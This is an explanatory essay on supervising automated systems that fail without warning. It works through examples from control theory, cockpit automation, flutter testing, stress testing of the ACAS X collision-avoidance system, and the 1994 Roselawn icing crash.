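# Supervising automated systems that give no warning before they fail

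## What makes a failure region unobservable

An automated system has an unobservable failure region when it can move from normal operation into conditions where it fails without any change that its supervisor can perceive. This problem occurs wherever a machine handles moment-to-moment control while a person, the operator, watches. Examples include airliner cockpits, the control rooms of nuclear plants and electricity grids, cars with driver assistance and, more recently, AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes the operator as "on the loop". An operator on the loop has no hands-on task but must be ready to take over when the automation goes wrong. By contrast, a driver changing gears in city traffic is in the loop, with direct control, and someone asleep while a coffee machine runs on a timer is out of it. The operator on the loop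 therefore needs some sign of when to take over.

### State, display and the point of no return

The state of a system, written x, is the set of quantities that determine what it can do next. For a car driving towards a wall, speed and distance from the wall are enough. The display, written y, is everything about the system that reaches the operator, such as dials, screens, sounds and the feel of a control wheel. A rule h maps the state to the display, y = h(x), and usually loses information. For example, if the car's speed is constant, its speedometer gives the same reading 200 metres from the wall as it does 2 metres from it.

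The failure region F is the set of states in which the system fails or becomes unsafe. Staying out of F from one moment to the next is not enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that some states outside F lead to failure whatever the controller does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 125 metres to stop.

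The recoverable region R, which control theorists call the viability kernel, is the set of states from which some available action still keeps the system out of F. The car is in R as long as its distance to the wall exceeds v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. An operator needs to know the margin, which is the distance between the present state and the edge of R. Computing R for an aircraft or a power plant is a substantial task.

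The edge of R rarely corresponds to a fixed value of a single variable. A speed of 30 metres per second is safe at 100 metres from the wall but too fast to avoid a crash at 20. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) similarly argues that separate thresholds on a few variables cannot in general capture the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, because safety depends on both the combination of values and the path the machine takes from one configuration to another.

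### The test

Compare two possible histories of the same system. In history A the state stays in R. In history B it leaves R at time t\*. The approach to failure is unobservable if both histories produce the same display up to that moment:

h(x_A(t)) = h(x_B(t)) for every t up to t\*.

If this holds, attention and training do not help, since the operator has nothing to notice. The test compares whole histories because a slow drift that is invisible at a glance can be obvious in an hour's record. Requiring exact equality is too strict for real instruments, where noise hides small differences, so the practical test is whether a person doing the job could tell A from B.

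The theory of discrete-event systems makes the same idea precise. It models a machine as a finite set of states linked by events, some of which sensors don't detect. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) distinguishes diagnosability from predictability. A fault is diagnosable if an observer can always determine, within a finite delay, that it has happened. It is predictable if an observer can always warn of it beforehand, without false alarms.

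*Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small air-heating unit as an example. In a healthy start, one sensor registers normal air flow, then another registers that the air has reached its target temperature. In a bad start, an air-quality sensor registers dust, the fan begins to vibrate (which no sensor detects), the fan clogs, and the heating coil overheats. In this model, every start with dust ends in a clogged fan, so the dust reading is enough to predict the fault.

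Without the dust sensor, the record of the bad start would be empty until the fan clogged. The record of a healthy start is also empty before the air begins to flow, so nobody could predict the fault. It could still be diagnosed, because the temperature reading would arrive with no flow reading before it, but by then the coil may be permanently damaged.

Dust is a less certain sign in reality than in the model. The tutorial *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) distinguishes between states where a fault could occur at the next step and states where a fault is certain to occur eventually. An operator who waits until a fault is certain may act too late, but acting whenever one is possible will lead to false alarms.

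### Five causes

A display can fail the test because no instrument measures the quantity that matters, or because the display omits the measurement. It can also fail because the automation compensates for changes in that quantity, because the edge of R moves while the displayed limit stays fixed, or because the change is too fast for anyone to act on. These problems need different remedies, and adding a sensor fixes only the first.

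Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, created a laboratory example of a missing measurement. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and its safety controller had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. Across 20 trials, a controller with a colour camera and an infrared camera always lifted it in time. A controller with only the colour camera failed 85% of the time. Twenty trials on one robot are too few to establish a precise failure rate, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

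The same experiment shows that raw accuracy can overstate how much a display reveals. A simple classifier using the colour images correctly identified whether the wax was overheating 87% of the time, but most images were of safe wax. When Kim and colleagues weighted safe and unsafe cases equally, accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimated that the colour image removed about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, and the infrared image about 80%.

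A display that reports failures accurately can still be of little use for predicting them. In a second task, the robot poured from an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The colour camera showed a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model rated a spill unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the model made that mistake once.

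Sometimes the measurement exists but the operator never gets it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, explains that the automation does not need the display. A designer asked to build a device that controls something has finished once the device works, so showing its workings to people looks like an extra. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that a screen ideal for normal running can hide abnormal conditions as they develop.

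Masking occurs when automation compensates for a growing disturbance, so that the controlled quantity looks normal. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage". The controller counteracts the changes, so the trend appears only when it is beyond control. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. According to Norman, the autopilot corrected the resulting turn until it reached the limit of its control. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. An autopilot can also mask the effects of ice building up on an aircraft.

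A moving boundary is harder to spot because every reading may be correct. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second with a warning set to sound at 40 metres from an obstacle. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres, with 15 to spare. On ice, braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres, so the warning comes too late. The speed, distance and warning are the same, but R has shrunk. As Hobbs and colleagues stress, the safe set depends on what the controller and its actuators can do, so any loss of braking, thrust or cooling moves the boundary. A limit can also be wrong from the start. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov reports that the flow was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis.

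Finally, the display may show the right information too late. The test covers this case provided that R allows for the operator's reaction time, so that a state counts as recoverable only if the operator can respond before recovery becomes impossible. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds and without earlier signs require a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Slow communication also reduces the time the operator has to respond. Wang and colleagues show that the operator of the air-heating unit can still predict the clogged fan if the dust reading arrives up to two events late. If the reading is three events late, it could arrive after the fan has clogged.

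### A tank that stays at 60 degrees

In an invented example of masking, a controller holds a tank of liquid at 60°C by opening a cooling valve. Deposits foul the cooling surface, and each minute the fouling adds one unit to the heat the valve must remove. The valve has ten units of spare cooling, called its authority, and the share of that authority in use is the control effort. Each unit of heat beyond what the valve can remove warms the tank by one degree a minute, and the tank fails at 80°C.

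For ten minutes the extra cooling exactly offsets the fouling, and the temperature does not change. After that the valve is fully open, the excess is t − 10 units, and the temperature is 60 + (t − 10)²/2.

| Minute | Fouling (units) | Spare cooling in use | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 60°C |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 60°C |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 60°C |
| 12 | 12 | 100% | 62°C |
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 68°C |
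| 16 | 16 | 100% | 78°C |

The tank reaches 80°C after 16.3 minutes. Suppose the operator can only shut off the heat source, which takes seven minutes to work. The operator would then have to act by minute 9.3, when the thermometer still reads 60°C. A clean tank would have produced the same temperature record, so the approach to failure is unobservable in the strict sense on a panel that shows only temperature. A high-temperature alarm set at 65°C sounds at minute 13.2, nearly four minutes too late.

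The valve position showed the trend throughout. It is an indicator, a measured or computed quantity that changes before the system reaches the failure region. An alert set for when half the spare cooling is in use would come at minute 5. Its lead time, the interval between the alert and the last moment at which the operator's action still works, would be 4.3 minutes. The valve position can also mislead, since a hot afternoon might use half the spare cooling until evening. A model of the clean tank that accounts for the weather would help distinguish fouling from hot weather. The residual, the difference between what the model predicts and what the instruments measure, would grow with the fouling and stay near zero on a hot day.

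Damping is how fast a disturbance dies away. A temperature that swings 8 degrees off target, then 4, then 2 is well damped. If the swings stay at 8 degrees, damping is zero, and if they grow from 8 to 10 to 12.5, damping is negative. A system can lose its damping while its average stays on target, so an operator who watches only the average will miss the loss.

### Asking people to watch

The operator in the tank example knew what to look for, but Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that people could keep watch for it. She wrote that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate what they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include monitoring, yet vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source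 that rarely changes. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and somebody must then notice when the alarm has stopped working. If the automation or a warning device fails without triggering an alert, that is a silent failure. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her second objection would hold even if operators paid better attention. When a computer decides faster than a person and uses more data, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer was used because human judgement was not good enough for the task, that judgement is also a poor standard for checking the results.

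Taking over from an automated system is no easier than monitoring it. Manual skill fades without use, and an operator out of practice may set the process oscillating and then not know whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms", automatic checks for unusual movement in the variables, systems that fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully, and regular practice by hand or on a simulator. Her paper is a short review with no experiment of its own, and it is persuasive because its arguments fit together well.

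In a 1990 article, the cognitive scientist Norman accepted that these difficulties existed but disagreed about their cause, which he attributed to missing feedback. He argued that automation had become powerful enough to take over from people, but not powerful enough to handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed. He compares a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. As an engine loses power, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, whereas the autopilot corrects without telling the crew.

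Norman cited a crash that involved no automation as evidence that automation was not to blame. In 1979 a commuter aircraft came in too low at Cape Cod, and its captain did not answer the first officer's calls because he was incapacitated, possibly dead. He had rarely answered calls before, so his silence seemed normal, although the steep descent and high speed should have caused concern. In a simulator study at United Airlines, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

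This supports the claim that silence is dangerous whether a person or an autopilot is flying. It does not show that feedback is enough, and another of Norman's cases suggests that it isn't. When a jet leaked fuel from one wing, the autopilot kept the plane level by slowly turning the control wheel, in view of all three crew members. Nobody mentioned the wheel until the second officer had noticed an odd fuel reading. In an informal simulator replay that Norman later took part in, the second officer also missed the wheel, despite having read the incident report. People missed information that was in plain view, which is close to what Bainbridge would have predicted.

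Norman conceded that the remedy was unfinished. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for rising control-wheel correction, but nobody knew how to catch the next anomaly in a different system, or how to inform a crew without nagging them. He also conceded that it might be better to remove some automation. In a later essay on self-driving cars, he said the danger is greatest when automation is mostly complete, because supervisors become complacent.

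Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, describe a harder case, in which automation cannot detect whether its model of the world is accurate and so takes actions that suit a different situation from the actual one. Barshi concludes from their work that designers who cannot rule out wrong behaviour should at least make sure it is not silent, and Woods (2025) has since extended the warning to AI agents with growing authority. But a system with a mistaken model may have no anomaly to report, and more feedback from it would repeat the mistake. The operator then needs a measurement that does not depend on that model. Both sides of the older argument are therefore partly right, since feedback is necessary but helps only if it is independent enough to be right, noticeable enough to reach an inattentive operator, and early enough to act on.

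### The order of the work

Supervision therefore takes five steps. The first is to find the failure regions through testing and accident records. The second is to check whether the display distinguishes a safe history from one that is leaving R. If it doesn't, the third is to look for an indicator that does. If no indicator is trustworthy, the fourth is to set a limit, either through automatic protection or through an exclusion region, meaning conditions the operator must not enter because nobody can show or monitor that they are safe. The last is to design the alert so that it gives the operator more time than they need. The order matters because each step uses the result of the one before. In the tank, we know that an alert at half the spare cooling is early enough only because someone had already worked out that the last useful moment was minute 9.3.

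## Finding failure regions before the system enters service

In the tank example, simple arithmetic gives the last useful moment to act, because the tank has a single fault that grows at a known rate. An aircraft or an electricity grid has many interacting variables, so its engineers usually have to search for the conditions in which it fails. They can run the system many times under random conditions, approach a suspected boundary in small steps, use a computer to search for failures in a simulator, or prove mathematically that certain conditions are safe.

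### Why ordinary testing misses small regions

Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Ten quantities with ten possible settings each make ten billion combinations, even without counting the different orders in which conditions can occur. Engineers therefore test the conditions they think matter, and they leave out failures that nobody imagined.

Drawing the conditions at random removes this bias, but small failure regions are still hard to hit. If a randomly drawn run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of producing no failures, and that record looks the same as one from a system with no failure region.

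A clean record does put a ceiling on p. To find it, ask how large p could be before a clean record had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The limit satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n tests without a failure. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million failure-free tests. If each test is an hour's flight, one aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. A simulator that completes ten runs a second would need three and a half days, which is why most of the methods below rely on simulation.

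One failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new system, and the count of runs restarts from zero unless they can show that the earlier results still apply.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble the conditions of service, and that the tester recognises every failure. Three million laps of the same dry track provide very little evidence about how safely a car drives on ice. Even when all three assumptions hold, the bound is an average over all conditions. Suppose a car fails once in a million trips overall, but every failure happens in freezing fog, which occurs on one trip in 10,000. In freezing fog the car fails once in a hundred trips. A driver setting out in freezing fog needs to know that rate, but the test report gives only the overall average.

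Random testing therefore works well for estimating how often a fairly common failure happens or for comparing two versions of a system, but it works poorly for locating a rare failure.

### Approaching the boundary in steps

When engineers know what kind of failure to expect, they can approach it gradually and measure how near it is. Test pilots do this when they expand the flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which an aircraft may fly. One danger they look for is flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration of the structure. A wing can both bend up and down and twist. Each of these patterns of vibration, called a mode, has its own frequency and damping. Twisting changes the lift, which bends the wing. Above a certain speed, the air adds energy to the combined motion faster than damping removes it, and the vibration grows until something breaks.

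At each test point, the crew holds a steady speed and altitude while engineers shake the structure and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If the damping looks adequate, the crew moves to a slightly higher speed. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reviews several decades of methods for exciting an aircraft in flight and extracting frequencies and damping from its response. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, the edge of the envelope is either the highest speed the engines can reach or, with a 15% margin for error, the point at which damping trends suggest that flutter may be near.

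This works only if damping falls early enough to produce a trend. Bennett (1982), in *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model*, warns that a vibration mode can become unstable after only a small increase in dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and the square of airspeed. A plot of damping against dynamic pressure may show little or no sign beforehand. Damping can even rise with speed until the modes begin to reinforce each other, because moving air damps a wing as well as exciting it.

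NASA built a small wing to test to destruction. It was 46 centimetres long, weighed 1.2 kilograms and flew attached to a fixture under an F-15 fighter. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) describes 21 test points at altitudes between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. At each one, the engineers recorded the wing's response to turbulence for 30 seconds, then shook it for 60 seconds using patches of a material that flexes under voltage, sweeping the frequency from 5 to 35 cycles a second. The wing broke up at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, at about 460 knots of equivalent airspeed, which adjusts for thinner air at altitude.

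The damping showed no trend towards instability until the wing was near 350 knots, about three quarters of its flutter speed. During a slow acceleration from Mach 0.825 to 0.830, Tech Briefs reports, the damping changed dramatically, and the wing lost its boom and roughly 30% of its structure. If the 15% margin had applied to speed, the limit would have been about 390 knots, so the trend would have appeared only 40 knots below that limit. The engineers had good damping estimates at only 15 of the 21 points, because the bending mode moved too little to measure at the other six.

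### Extrapolating from safe speeds

In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a quantity that falls more steadily than damping. Their flutter margin, F, combines the frequencies of the two modes with the rates at which they decay. It comes from Routh's criterion, a standard test of whether the equations of motion have solutions that die away. For a system with two modes, the criterion reduces to a single number that is positive when the system is stable and zero at the onset of flutter. With β₁ and β₂ for the decay rates and ω₁ and ω₂ for the frequencies, one way to write it is

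F = [4β₁β₂ / (β₁ + β₂)²] × [¼(ω₂² − ω₁²)² + ½(β₁ + β₂)²(ω₁² + ω₂²) + ¼(β₁ + β₂)⁴].

The first bracket drops to zero when either mode loses its damping, which is the definition of onset. The largest part of the second bracket is usually the gap between the two frequencies. In classical flutter the airflow draws the frequencies together as speed rises, and that can begin long before either mode loses damping. F therefore declines while the damping still looks comfortable, as in this invented example:

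| Dynamic pressure | Decay rates (per second) | Frequencies (radians per second) | F, relative to the first test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 30 and 60 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 33 and 58 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 1.7 and 3.5 | 36 and 55 | 0.39 |

Both modes decay faster at each step, so an engineer watching only the damping would conclude that the wing was becoming safer. In a simplified theory of the airflow, F is a quadratic function of dynamic pressure, so engineers fit a line or a shallow curve to the safe measurements and find where it crosses zero. A straight line through the three values of F reaches zero at a pressure of about 106.

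Bennett tried this on a wind-tunnel wing. In his calculations for Mach 0.6, the damping of the critical mode changed slope and then vanished at a pressure between 130 and 155 pounds per square foot, while F followed nearly a straight line except close to zero pressure. But the method needs accurate values for both modes, and the second mode is often so heavily damped near flutter that it is hard to measure. When Bennett left out the damping and used only the frequencies, he overestimated the flutter pressure at Mach 0.9 by 30%, an error in the dangerous direction. When he used measured values for the first mode, scatter made it impossible to predict flutter from data below 80 pounds per square foot.

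Lind compared the flutter margin with other methods on the NASA wing, using measurements at three altitudes for each Mach number. One of them, the flutterometer, begins with a theoretical model of the wing and widens its uncertainty until it covers the flight measurements. It then calculates the highest speed at which every version of the model is still stable. The predicted flutter speeds, in feet per second, were:

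| Mach number | Damping trend | Flutter margin | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 664 | none | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | none | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | none | none | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | none | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | none | 843 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 852 | 871 |

"None" means the fitted curve gave a negative or imaginary speed. The flutter margin's prediction was almost exactly right at Mach 0.80, but there was no valid prediction at Mach 0.70 or below, where at most two of the three measurements were usable. The wing's frequencies stayed apart until very close to onset, so the early decline that makes F useful was weaker than expected from theory.

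These errors look smaller than they are because true speed barely changes with altitude at a fixed Mach number. At Mach 0.80, the speeds at the three test altitudes range only from about 830 to 862 feet per second. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so the other reference speeds come from a model. That weakens the evidence for the flutterometer, which also relies on a model, although its errors were on the safe side every time. Lind recommends using the flutterometer at low speeds and relying more on flight measurements as the aircraft nears the predicted boundary.

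Stepwise expansion works when engineers understand a failure's physics well enough to say which quantity should shrink as the failure approaches. It finds nothing off the chosen path, and the boundary it finds applies only to the aircraft as tested. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) report that NASA's experimental X-56A has flown beyond its flutter speed because an active control system kept the vibration in check. A fault in that system would move the boundary, as ice does for the braking car.

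### Searching a simulator for failures

Engineers can push a simulated system past the point of failure without breaking anything, so a program can search for failures deliberately. In this approach, called falsification, an engineer writes down a requirement and the program varies the inputs until it finds a run that violates the requirement.

The search program scores each run by how far it was from failing, a measure engineers call robustness. Suppose a landing aircraft must stay within 20 metres of the runway's centre line. A run that strays 5 metres scores 15, the distance left, and a run that strays 18 metres scores 2. Ordinary testing would count both as passes, but the program uses the scores to choose more inputs like those of the second run. A run that strays 23 metres scores −3 and is a counterexample.

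In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a system that lands a light aircraft using a camera. Automatic landing normally depends on expensive radio equipment at the airport, which small airfields lack. The system finds the runway in the camera image, estimates the aircraft's position and steers it down the last 800 metres of the approach. The researchers wrote the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always or eventually happen. They checked these requirements against data from two real flights, one airline and one private, because a badly written requirement would make ordinary landings count as failures. They then used a tool called Breach to search for violations in a commercial flight simulator.

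If falsification scores runs on the quantity that the automation holds steady, masking hides the danger from the search as well as from the operator. Every run of the fouled tank that ended within ten minutes would receive the same score, so the scores would not guide the search toward worse fouling. Engineers should therefore score runs on control effort and other internal quantities, which a simulator can usually supply even when the operator's display does not.

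The search can also return failures that nobody needs to worry about. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no automated driver could avoid the collision. A program that looks for the worst violation may keep finding such events, so their method looks for the most probable path to failure instead.

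### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing begins with a model of the disturbances that the system might meet, such as gusts or the movements of other aircraft. At each time step t the model gives the probability p(xₜ | sₜ) of a disturbance xₜ when the simulator is in state sₜ. The search looks for the sequence of disturbances that makes the product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

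as large as possible while still ending in failure. A failure that takes three disturbances with a probability of one in ten each has a probability of one in a thousand. It matters more than a failure that takes a single disturbance with a probability of one in 10,000.

Lee and colleagues used a learning program to search for likely failures by choosing the disturbances in each run. Each step adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the program's score, so less likely disturbances result in lower scores. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total is highest for the most probable path. The program also receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it ends safely, which shows how close the run came to failure. With a large enough bonus, the program looks first for a failure and then for a more likely version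 of it.

The program chooses which runs to try using Monte Carlo tree search, which treats the possible runs as branches of a tree. It returns more often to branches that have scored well, but adds a bonus to the scores of those it has seldom tried. When it reaches the end of the explored part, it finishes the run with random choices and uses the result to update the scores along that branch.

Commercial software often hides its internal state, which would normally prevent the search from going back to an earlier moment. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling only the seeds, the starting numbers from which the simulator generates its random events. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the same arrangement and explains that it is used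 because the simulator has too many parts to control each one explicitly.

### Stress testing a collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system then in service on airliners. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The team sent its results to the developers. In 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard.

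The team defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They took the two aircraft's starting positions from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace, and chose situations likely to lead to a conflict. Both aircraft carried ACAS X and had perfect sensors. Simulated pilots obeyed the system's first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Until they responded, they flew as the search directed, within the patterns found in the radar data. The search made 2,000 attempts at each two-aircraft encounter and 1,000 at each three-aircraft one.

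The team also ran a differential version, which simulates two systems side by side and rewards the program when one fails and the other does not.

| Search | Starting encounters | Near mid-air collisions found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 encounters |

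The encounters in the first row were dangerous to begin with, and the program was trying to make them worse, so the 18 failures do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. The other 82 encounters may also have contained failures that the search missed. In the differential searches, the program kept its ten best paths from each encounter, so the 28 failures came from 27,000 paths it had already selected as promising.

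The details of the failures are more informative than the count. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the delay before the next response left too little time, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures involved fast turns, sudden climbs or descents, or pilots who briefly manoeuvred against the instruction before complying. Most failures required several of these factors together, and the team judged many of them very unlikely in real flying.

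The three-aircraft search exposed a problem in the logic. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go round it. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, got the same instruction, and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem, but the search found it without using that knowledge, which is some evidence that the method can find real defects.

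On the same two-aircraft encounters, with equal computing time on a laptop, random sampling found no near collisions. The stress test therefore has a clear advantage when computing time is limited, although random sampling can find near collisions with enough runs. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of almost six million random encounters, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1.7 per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. Engineers can tell which system is safer overall only from a study of that kind. The stress test shows developers which sequence of events to examine, so an engineer assessing a critical system should ask for both.

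### Proving that a region is safe

A mathematical proof can show, within its assumptions, that no failures remain, which neither kind of simulation can do. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the geometric configurations in which an ACAS X instruction is safe, proved the result with theorem-proving software, and compared it with the instructions the system actually gives.

In a simplified case, two aircraft fly level at the same altitude and close at 800 feet per second. ACAS X instructs one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot takes five seconds to respond, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity and reaches the required rate 3.1 seconds later, having gained 39 feet. The remaining 61 of the required 100 feet of vertical separation take another 2.4 seconds. The manoeuvre therefore needs about 10.6 seconds, in which the aircraft close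 by about 8,400 feet. Adding the 500 feet of horizontal separation gives a boundary of about 8,900 feet, inside which the instruction comes too late.

The full proof covers every combination of distance, height and speed within its assumptions, including those that no simulation tried. Once engineers have the safe region, they can check each of the system's instructions against it. Jeannin and colleagues found cases where an instruction from the version they examined conflicted with their theorem. Developers can use these conflicts to find where the first instruction is not enough by itself. A conflict does not mean that the aircraft will collide, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an instruction a few seconds later. The proof had to be extended to cover these follow-up instructions.

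Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods scale poorly to large and complex systems, so engineers apply them to simplified models or to parts of the system. Proof is most useful for a small component with a precise requirement, such as the logic that switches control to an automatic protection. If an attempted proof fails without producing a counterexample, engineers still do not know whether the system is safe.

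### Every method depends on its model

A proof or a search can find only the failures that its model contains. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) object that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limited how far their guarantees applied in real airspace. The paper instead models the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft is a player whose moves are unpredictable.

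The stress tests assumed perfect sensors, so they could not find failures that begin with a bad measurement. They also assumed that pilots always comply after a fixed delay, which excluded pilots who hesitate or ignore the instruction. Some simplifications made the results too pessimistic. The simulation left out the early traffic alerts that ACAS X gives before an instruction, which would probably deter some of the sudden manoeuvres it found. In the landing study, the team trained the runway detector on 450 images from the simulator they used for the search, so the search could not show how the detector copes with real cameras and weather. The flutter margin assumes that two modes are involved, and Bennett mentions a case in which extrapolation went wrong near flutter, possibly because more than two modes were involved.

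Using several methods helps only if they make different assumptions. If a simulation and a proof both assume that the pilot responds within five seconds, their results will match but will be wrong for a pilot who takes nine. In the example above, those four extra seconds move the boundary from 8,900 feet to about 12,100. Supervisors therefore need the list of assumptions along with the list of failures, because a reaction time or sensor error larger than assumed shrinks the recoverable region, and the test report will not show the change.

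## Finding failure regions from accidents and fleet data

Routine flights continue to test an aircraft after it enters service. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, logs in about two months the three million hours that would take a single test aircraft centuries. Those flights also include weather that no tester chose, worn parts, and crews who respond late. A failure region that certification missed therefore tends to appear in service, often as a few puzzling incidents before the first serious accident. Someone then has to notice that the incidents are related and act on them.

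### The crash at Roselawn

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, a French-built ATR 72 turboprop, was circling over Indiana in freezing drizzle, waiting to continue to Chicago. It rolled suddenly as it descended and crashed near Roselawn, killing all 68 people on board. The second volume of the official US report, the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), contains a long reply from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The two agencies disagreed bitterly about who should have foreseen the accident, but much less about what happened to the wing.

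An ATR clears ice from the front edge of its wings with boots, rubber strips that inflate to crack the ice off. Small cloud droplets freeze near the front edge, where the boots can reach them. Drizzle drops are larger, and some of their water freezes further back. On flight 4184, this ice formed a ridge behind the boots and ahead of the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft. US rules required manufacturers to show that their aircraft could fly safely in a defined range of icing conditions, and this drizzle was well outside that range.

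The ATR's ailerons have no hydraulic power, so the pilot or autopilot works directly against the force of the air. The air's twisting force about the aileron's hinge, called the hinge moment, is roughly −kδ for a small deflection δ. Normally k is positive, so the air pushes the aileron back towards neutral. If the airflow breaks away from the wing behind a ridge of ice, k can become negative. The air then pushes the aileron further in the direction it has already moved, which engineers call aileron hinge moment reversal.

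The crew had been circling with the flaps extended 15 degrees, a setting the manuals did not provide for in a holding pattern. Flaps add lift, so the aircraft flies with its nose lower. When the crew retracted them in the descent, the wing had to meet the air at a steeper angle to produce the same lift. The hinge moment reversed, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled. The autopilot had been holding the ailerons until then, so the pilots could not feel any change in the force on the ailerons.

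### Five earlier incidents

In its draft report, the NTSB gave three causes. ATR had not fully told airlines what it knew about how freezing drizzle and rain affected the aircraft's control and autopilot. The DGAC, the French regulator, had not adequately supervised the aircraft type or required the necessary corrections. The DGAC had also failed to pass on information from earlier incidents to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in time. The NTSB relied on five earlier icing incidents, three in the United States (at Mosinee, Burlington and Newark) and two on Ryanair and Air Mauritius aircraft, which it claimed had already revealed the hinge moment reversal.

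The BEA rejected all three causes. It said the recorder data showed that four of the incidents were stalls that occurred after crews had left the de-icing off, flown too slowly or set the wrong propeller speed. At Mosinee and Burlington the hinge moment changed briefly, but only after the stall had begun. At Newark there was too much turbulence to tell from the data. The BEA added that the NTSB had led the Mosinee investigation, seen the same evidence as everyone else, and made no recommendations.

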